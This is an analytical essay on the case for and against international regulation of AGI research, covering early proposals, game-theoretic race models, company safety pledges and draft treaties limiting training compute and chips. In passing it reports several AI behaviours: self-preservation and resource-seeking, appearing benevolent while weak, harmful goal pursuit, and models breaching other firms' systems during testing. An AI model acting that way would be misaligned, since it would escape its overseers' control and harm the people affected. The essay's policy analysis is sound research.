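# International regulation of AGI research: the case for and against

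## What regulating AGI research means, and who has proposed it

International regulation of AGI research would mean governments agreeing on common rules for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Supporters think that AGI could cause a global disaster and that one country's laws would not be enough to prevent it. Many critics accept that the risk is real but doubt that rules would work. A small number of writers began the debate in the late 1990s and the 2000s, when most computer scientists thought AGI was far off.

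### The terms

Narrow AI performs well only in particular tasks or fields. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. A system that has learned one of these cannot apply what it knows to another. The boundary between narrow AI and AGI is unclear. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, divide the two sharply but admit in a footnote that they do so only for simplicity. According to Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, people mean different things by "human-level intelligence" and no test is universally accepted. *A Definition of AGI*, an attempt by a large group of researchers to make the concept measurable, opens with the complaint that AGI had no concrete definition. A legislator who wants to restrict AGI research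 therefore has no settled definition to work from.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He did not require them to be conscious. The term spread independently of his paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he got it from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who suggested it for a book title, and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

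Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most writers never define it more exactly than that. The usual account of how it might arise is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. One system designs a more capable successor, which is better at design and produces a more capable one still, until the process reaches some limit. The pace depends heavily on how much of the work humans still do. If the machines' share takes almost no time, halving the human share at most doubles the pace, but cutting it to one per cent makes development about a hundred times as fast as when humans did everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy use this arithmetic to warn that progress could look reassuringly gradual until quite late.

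Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model using a body of data, and each adjustment takes operations, so the total gives a rough idea of the effort behind the model. The number of operations a computer performs is its speed, in operations per second, multiplied by its running time. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 peaked at 10^16 operations per second. Running at that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

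### Rules on research, rules on products

A rule on products applies when a company sells a system or puts it to use. The law requires a car to pass tests before it goes on the road, for example, but regulates engineers' workshop experiments much less. A rule on research or training applies earlier, to the work of creating a system. It might forbid an experiment, cap the compute, or require a laboratory to ask permission first.

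People who worry about AGI want rules on research because they think development itself is dangerous. In an extended abstract on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) count this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered whether a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, but judged it extremely improbable. By contrast, numerous scholars see a real chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe before anyone decides to use it as a weapon. Rules on products would probably not address this danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited existing calls to regulate high-frequency trading and expected more rules for AI applications with a major impact on society, but they doubted that such rules would carry over to basic research.

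Regulation can also be national or international. A country can regulate its own laboratories directly, whereas an international rule binds states, which must then impose it on their laboratories. An international rule can therefore fail because states never agree to it, or because one of them agrees but doesn't enforce it. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI regulation has to overcome both problems, since even one nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe. Some of the proposals they collected are national ones addressed to the US government, though the same reasoning would apply to other countries.

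The proposals are mostly a response to the fear that an AGI might act in ways its makers did not want, even if they meant well. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, and it can do great harm in the process out of indifference. Specifying a better goal is hard. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, which alters people's brains so that their desires are as easy as possible to satisfy. Testing might miss such a fault because, as Shulman and Armstrong point out, a system could appear benevolent while it is weak and cause harm once it is powerful. A separate worry is what governments or companies might deliberately do with an AGI that obeys them.

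### The early proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy gathered the early calls for rules, most of which give little detail. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a law under which a federal catastrophic risks assessment board would review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. His scheme covers hazardous science in general, and he thought that efforts dedicated to AGI could wait while people gathered more information.

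Sotala and Yampolskiy answer this sort of patience by comparing AGI to asteroid impacts. Even at a pessimistic estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact every hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next century is below 0.1 per cent, yet people still consider the subject worth studying. They thought AGI was considerably more likely than that within the same century. This is a decent argument for studying AGI early, but it has little bearing on whether a board should have the power to stop it.

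Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed review boards modeled on the institutional review boards that already oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. The boards would evaluate research for its bearing on AGI. AGI-related work would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to partial or complete bans, while safety work would be encouraged. Researchers are already used to such boards, which is an advantage. But a university board has authority over university staff, and it is unclear what authority it would have over a private company. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one of today's two AI races as a contest among a handful of companies, so this gap is large.

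Both boards would decide case by case. At least as Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise them, neither scheme has a measurable trigger like a compute threshold, so both would depend on whether the members could recognise dangerous research.

The sociologist James Hughes proposed regulating AGI with the same mechanisms as previous technologies, through state agencies responsible for it and global cooperation. But legislation tends to lag behind technology, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, and a lag that is tolerable with most inventions would be much less so if anything like an intelligence explosion is possible.

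Bill Hibbard called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs value the long-term well-being of humans, so the rules would cover machines' values as well as who builds them. He did not go into much detail about how this would work, and a machine's values would presumably be harder to inspect than a building. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite him as a careful advocate of government regulation, and then ask whether it would simply push development into more permissive countries or underground. Hibbard also favoured open-source development of AGI, but not as an alternative to regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that Wilson's draft scheme for an international treaty was possibly the most detailed proposal of the period.

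### The 2015 survey and its verdict

Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he and Yampolskiy published their survey in *Physica Scripta*. They sort the responses to AGI risk into actions by society, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and designs that make the AGI itself safe. The societal responses include regulating research, doing nothing, integrating AGIs into existing law and markets, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up, and relinquishing AGI research altogether. They list regulation and relinquishment separately, but people who argue about "a ban" often confuse the two.

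They consider the case for doing nothing fairly, then reject it. They say that justifying it would require confidence that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that very little effective work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They argue that experts disagree too widely for anyone to be sure whether AGI is near or remote.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a middle course between inaction and regulation, which is to fund safety work with public or charitable money. McGinnis would have the government fund research into safe AGI and leave the rest of the field alone. Legg proposed an organisation that would back promising safety-minded teams, as a venture capitalist would, and stop funding those that made no significant progress. Funding and review boards could both be used to speed up safety work relative to capability work. Sotala and Yampolskiy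 see a problem with this, because nobody knows which advances to hold back. For instance, better communication networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to reach, or might make those machines more resilient to attack.

They list many problems with regulation itself. There is no clear way to define dangerous AGI. Secret development might be easier than with nuclear weapons, and detecting it might require mass surveillance, which is ethically problematic and unpopular. States have struggled to cooperate on disarmament and climate change. A country that limits its own research may give others an incentive to hurry. Developers who see the rules as an annoyance may follow only the letter of them, and interest groups would lobby over the wording.

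Despite these difficulties, Sotala and Yampolskiy are "generally supportive of regulation". They note that international regulation has succeeded for many technologies, so the difficulties can sometimes be overcome. They regard an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible scenarios and think the world should avoid it if at all possible, even if one doubts that regulation will be effective. They concede that the most effective approach remains unclear. They class regulation among the promising medium-term measures but put their long-term hopes in designing safe systems, which suggests that they valued regulation largely as a way to gain time.

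Their case is fairly thin. They don't name the successful precedents they appeal to, so a reader can't tell how closely any of them resembles AGI. The danger of an arms race shows how much is at stake, but not whether regulation would prevent the race or intensify it, and they list the second possibility among their own worries. Yampolskiy was also assessing a group of proposals that included his own. Still, the reasoning has some force. When the alternative is terrible, a measure with modest odds of success can be worth trying if a failed attempt would do little damage, though Goertzel and Pitt deny that it would.

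### Gubrud, Shulman, and Goertzel and Pitt

Sotala and Yampolskiy draw on three sets of early writers to discuss the obstacles to regulation. Not all of these writers opposed regulation, though the discussion can easily give that impression.

Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He discussed controlling arms that nations might make with nanotechnology and AI, not limiting AGI research. He concluded that the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system, and that such regimes would require "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint".

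In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered the claim that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any regulation, and examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Two years later, he and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate.

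Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, of the company Novamente, were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. They concluded that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI, that a failed attempt to ban it could be far riskier than no ban, and that the practical task is to guide its development.

Only Goertzel and Pitt oppose regulation; Gubrud, Shulman and Armstrong describe obstacles to controls they think valuable. Gubrud grants that an outright ban on assemblers (molecular-scale manufacturing machines) in weapons production is easy to dismiss as impractical and unverifiable. But he complains that people who dismiss it lose sight of what arms control mostly depends on, the will to control dangerous weapons, and he thinks states can do much where that will exists. Shulman and Armstrong expect that an outright ban on AI would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They think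 an agreement could still be highly beneficial if it averted an arms race and allowed more controlled development, with the benefits shared among all powers.

Goertzel and Pitt's argument is also narrower than their reputation suggests. Nearly all of it concerns a ban, and much of it would not apply to a review board or a modest reporting duty. Still, one of their nine recommendations is to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later, and they had their own project aimed at this.

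### The law in 2026

As of October 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement that restricts AGI research. In June, Ferguson wrote that nobody meaningfully regulates the race among the companies or the race between the two superpowers, and that only financial and physical limits constrain them. He saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement, though diplomacy in 2026 might still produce one. He also wrote that the US federal government has resisted the states' initiatives and left responsibility to Congress.

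The closest thing to a binding agreement is probably the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is open to countries outside Europe. Its parties commit to keeping activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But with limited exceptions, the convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, the work that a treaty on AGI research would have to cover.

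## Why the danger is said to need international rules

A government can ban the sale of a dangerous product within its borders but has no power over a laboratory experiment abroad. Shulman and Armstrong base their case for AI arms control on this exposure to risks from other countries. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, while the rewards of being first would go mostly to one developer or state. Each developer therefore weighs all of its possible gain against only its own small share of the possible loss, and takes more risk than the developers would choose together. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Overfishing is a familiar example, since each boat keeps its own catch but all the boats lose out when the fish are gone.

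Shulman and Armstrong think the reward for being first could be enormous. A small lead in ordinary military technology, such as drones, doesn't upset the balance of power, because a state slightly behind can still deter attack with older weapons. But in an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Gaps of that length are realistic. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain took part in it. The argument depends on the explosion being fast, since a slower one would make the reward smaller.

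Speed also reduces safety. With more computing power, AI systems can run faster or in more copies, but then people can no longer supervise them in detail. Developers will disagree about how dangerous this is, and Shulman and Armstrong expect those with the most optimistic estimates, or the most careless attitudes, to take the lead. This can happen even when developers mean well, because those who honestly underestimate the danger will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

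### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when somebody uses them, and deterrence gives states a strong reason not to. Shulman and Armstrong argue that one more nuclear power therefore adds only limited danger, especially for countries that an existing nuclear power protects. Deterrence can't prevent an accident during AGI development, because an accident doesn't involve a decision to attack.

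Biological research may be a closer precedent, because the research itself has caused harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the anthrax outbreak that a Soviet weapons laboratory caused in Sverdlovsk and the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, whose virus probably came from a laboratory.

Countries would also lose more by forgoing advanced AI than by forgoing nuclear weapons. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion, one participant observes that if no country builds nuclear weapons, they all end up about as well off as after a close race and save the money, whereas if none builds advanced AI, they all give up what could be very large benefits.

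### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the collective-action argument into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

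A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, and the aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a level of safety s that no team would want to leave while the others keep to it. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

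- It now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. This happens with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Each of these races replaces a rival's project, worth s(1 − e) to the team on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the races anyway, and in those it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

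At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams are completely safe whenever μ is at least ne. This is the same formula as in the paper.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. The teams in the model cut corners because each is afraid of losing to the others, even though none of them wants a disaster or misjudges the odds.

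### Why knowing more can make things worse

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
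| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A weak team has little chance of winning if it is careful, so it loses little by being careless. But it can act on this only if it knows it is weak.

When every team has full information, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses when its rival wins. Overtaking is the better choice if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety down to Δ/e to stay in front. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

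This result is less robust than the rest of the model. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors defended the no-information case by arguing that teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI was. That is a poor description of companies that release new models every few months. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, so the higher score doesn't always win. They still find ignorance at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead almost settles the race. Otherwise openness helps, because states that turn out to be far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles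 and the Soviet Union had 4.

### What an agreement would change

In the model, an agreement could reduce the risk by changing any of the three quantities in the formula. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and pursuing joint projects; lowering n by merging teams; and raising μ by steering research towards methods where risk-taking gains little. For five teams at full enmity with μ = 1, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 80 to 60 per cent. Merging the five teams into two instead cuts it to 50 per cent, and doing both cuts it to zero.

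An agreement could also set the level of safety directly. If every team gives up the same amount of safety, nobody's chance of winning changes, so the corner-cutting gains them nothing as a group. The paper mentions agreements to leave the equilibrium but doesn't work out what happens if only one side keeps to the rule. Its assumptions are enough to do so. For two teams, A and B, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities:

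| | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A rule for A only | 1.00 | 0.82 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| A rule for both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

I find the middle row surprising, and it complicates the usual argument.

A national rule helps even country A, which adopts it, because its rival B has less reason to cut corners when its competitor is careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model with a similar implication. According to a summary from the university where two of them work (UChicago Harris, 2026), a company that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. The case for an international rule is that binding B as well helps A even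 more and removes the remaining risk. B, however, does slightly better by staying out.

### How far the assumptions hold

The 2013 model has one race, one winner and one decision per team. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. Pacing means that the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint without a treaty, and at intermediate risk an agreement might only need to move the firms from racing to pacing.

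Information also has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that, when the risk is high relative to profits, prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If these firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up first.

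The 2013 model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between the two, and they spend more on speed when there are more of them. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can improve safety, so limiting computing power could make them less safe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part and racing gives them a chance to win.

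The teams also learn nothing along the way. A participant in *AI arms race* objected that a laboratory might invest much more in safety once its leaders came to see their work as dangerous. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, though the advantage of moving first can also make them deploy too early. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests carry risks too. Each team's caution then protects both, so each is tempted to leave the caution to the other.

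The percentages in the 2013 model are therefore not useful as forecasts. Its result that hostility and more rivals tend to increase the danger looks more reliable than its result about information.

### What people and companies have done

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

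The experiment supported neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe play. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people act when their carelessness endangers everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

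The clearest case of a company weakening a commitment is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under its earlier policy, it was supposed to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it removed this commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, and now argued that a pause by responsible developers alone could make the world "less safe". According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it doesn't lead its competitors. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline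 Threat From US Government*).

The company's own explanation is close to what the collective-action argument predicts. There may have been other causes. In the same week, the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic rolled back its safeguards, though Duffy and Eadicicco say it isn't clear that the two were related. Anthropic also blamed the political climate in Washington.

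Anthropic's argument about pausing doesn't follow from the 2013 model, in which one team dropping out makes everyone safer. At full enmity, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80 to 75 per cent. Anthropic must also assume that the remaining developers are less careful than the one that leaves. That may be true, but a company has an obvious interest in believing it.

OpenAI may have made its commitments conditional as well. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an unsigned web article, reports a clause that would let OpenAI relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model first. Even if the report is right, the clause's existence doesn't show that OpenAI has used it.

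In November 2026, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Competition evidently doesn't rule out a voluntary delay of several weeks, but it seems to have more effect on open-ended promises to stop. Amodei said that only law could ensure widespread compliance.

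### Whether the danger is too speculative

All these arguments assume that a catastrophe is possible, and nobody has ever seen an AGI cause one. The 2013 model stipulates that a team without precautions will cause a disaster. No government can measure μ or e, and a government that restricted research would give up real benefits on the basis of a theory. Shulman and Armstrong concede that AI's near-term gains far outweigh its near-term drawbacks, and that restricting those gains because of a distant and unpredictable advance would be very hard politically.

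One reply is that the danger doesn't depend on a single scenario. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe both a sudden jump in capability and a gradual route, in which people hand more and more decisions to AGIs because the AGIs do the work better and more cheaply, until replacing them becomes very difficult. Someone who dismisses an intelligence explosion still has to answer this second argument. There is also now some evidence that development can harm outsiders. Scripps News reports that AI models breached other companies' systems during testing in 2026. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they happened before anyone had put the models to their intended use.

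A low probability doesn't remove the collective-action problem either. Consider a version of the 2013 model in which a project with no precautions has a 10 per cent chance of disaster instead of a certain one. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's expected payoff by at least 0.9ε through a better chance of winning, and lowers it by only 0.05ε through the added risk of disaster. Both teams therefore take no precautions, and the risk of disaster is the full 10 per cent. That is lower than the original 50 per cent, but under the sceptic's estimate the teams have even less reason to be careful.

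Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built may favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that moderate uncertainty widens the range of cases in which a mutual pause is rational, because neither state can be sure that there is a race to win. Doubt about whether superintelligence would be dangerous has the opposite effect, since a state that expects little harm from losing control has little reason to pause. The objection is therefore strongest against a burdensome ban, which is hard to justify without a fairly confident estimate of the danger. It is much weaker against light rules that governments could relax if the danger turned out to be small.

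## What an international agreement would contain

An agreement on AGI research could be as mild as a duty to report large experiments or as strict as a worldwide ban, and many people who call for one don't specify which they want. Three proposals are detailed enough to examine part by part.

Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, proposed a single treaty for AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. He thought only bioengineering already threatened a global catastrophe, but he expected the fields to overlap and wanted a treaty that could cover new dangers without further negotiations.

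Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a draft treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that can automate AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion.

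In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. It would stop the training of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) for about ten years by changing the kind of chip that factories make. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus, and three of the group defended it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

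| | 2013 treaty | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Experts find grounds for concern | The treaty enters into force | The US and China agree to pause |
| Main prohibition | Whatever the experts restrict | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Making chips that can train new models |
| Main check | Laboratories register and open their records | Inspectors at data centres; intelligence agencies | A census of old chips; monitoring of factories |
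| Response to violations | Fines, liability, court orders | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | The agreement breaks down and both sides lose its benefits |
| End | Developers rebut the concern | Developers can build superintelligence safely | About ten years pass |

### What sets the rules in motion

Wilson's treaty rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that states may or must act against a serious hazard before scientists know how likely it is. Existing treaties differ in how much the principle requires. The UN climate convention states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures. The convention on trade in endangered species goes further and requires its parties to act in the best interest of the species when in doubt. Wilson wants an obligation of that kind because uneven protection would leave everyone exposed to the least careful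 state.

A body of experts would decide whether the available data show "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk is above the acceptable level. If the experts found such grounds, every state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers knew more, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the experts could order precautions against the worst case, as long as the cost was modest. One of Wilson's examples is a compulsory failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. This example assumes that somebody knows how to build a failsafe that a superintelligence can't bypass.

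This test is hard to apply to AGI because the result depends on what counts as acceptable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Many people would call that reasonable grounds for concern, in which case AGI research has already met the test. A panel that wanted evidence from actual accidents could just as easily find that it hasn't. Wilson proposes letting the public influence the threshold through consultations and civil society members on the expert body, but he doesn't say what the threshold should be.

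The MIRI draft requires no such finding, because its limits apply once the treaty is in force. It presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent or danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead.

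The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify that the other is doing so.

### Limits on training and chips

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The cap is low enough to prohibit runs that developers have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues defend the limits by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They also want a margin of safety, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and better algorithms keep making the same compute more effective.

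A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them but might be able to prevent large modifications. The treaty's technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even if they exceeded the main limit.

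Inspectors can't observe a total number of operations directly, so the draft also regulates the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

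Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, and say that the cap on unmonitored clusters would make illegally large runs "infeasibly slow". By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years, so the cap protects the main ban well. But a run of 10^23 FLOP would take only about ten weeks, so somebody with 16 unregistered chips could break the limit on modifying older models, and the draft would have to rely on other means to catch them.

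The hardwired pause changes the chips themselves. Training a model repeatedly calculates and stores new weights, whereas running a finished model, called inference, uses the existing weights unchanged. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training requires, and that makers could set it to run only models that had passed some safety standard.

One version is a chip with a single model's architecture and weights built into its circuits, which makes it useless for training a different model. According to Mint, chips of this kind already exist but aren't very attractive to buyers, because newer models soon replace the ones they run. A long pause would remove that drawback.

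Existing chips would stay in use while factories prepared to make inference-only chips. Governments would register the existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as replacements became available. Fithian thinks registration is realistic because companies that buy expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim savings. New supply would be easier to control, since only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on a single German company for the mirrors.

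The two designs differ in how much time they leave if a country withdraws. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with a large stock of ordinary AI chips might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. A country without those chips or the factories that make them might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Scher and colleagues still allow the chips because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI. If inference-only chips work as described, countries could keep using AI after giving up the hardware they would need to build superintelligence quickly. The dangerous period would then be the transition, while the old chips are still running.

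### Who decides and who checks

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. A director-general with a four-year term could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block a lasting change, even if a new discovery had made the existing limits unsafe.

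A laboratory planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the US and China, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. A run of that size takes about a week on half a million dollars' worth of chips, so a university in Brazil or Japan would need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a fairly ordinary experiment. Scher and colleagues argue that giving these two countries control reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Those are reasonable arguments that the arrangement would be effective, but other governments may resent it.

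The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. But the draft leaves both countries free to use their own intelligence services, which they would probably trust more than any joint body.

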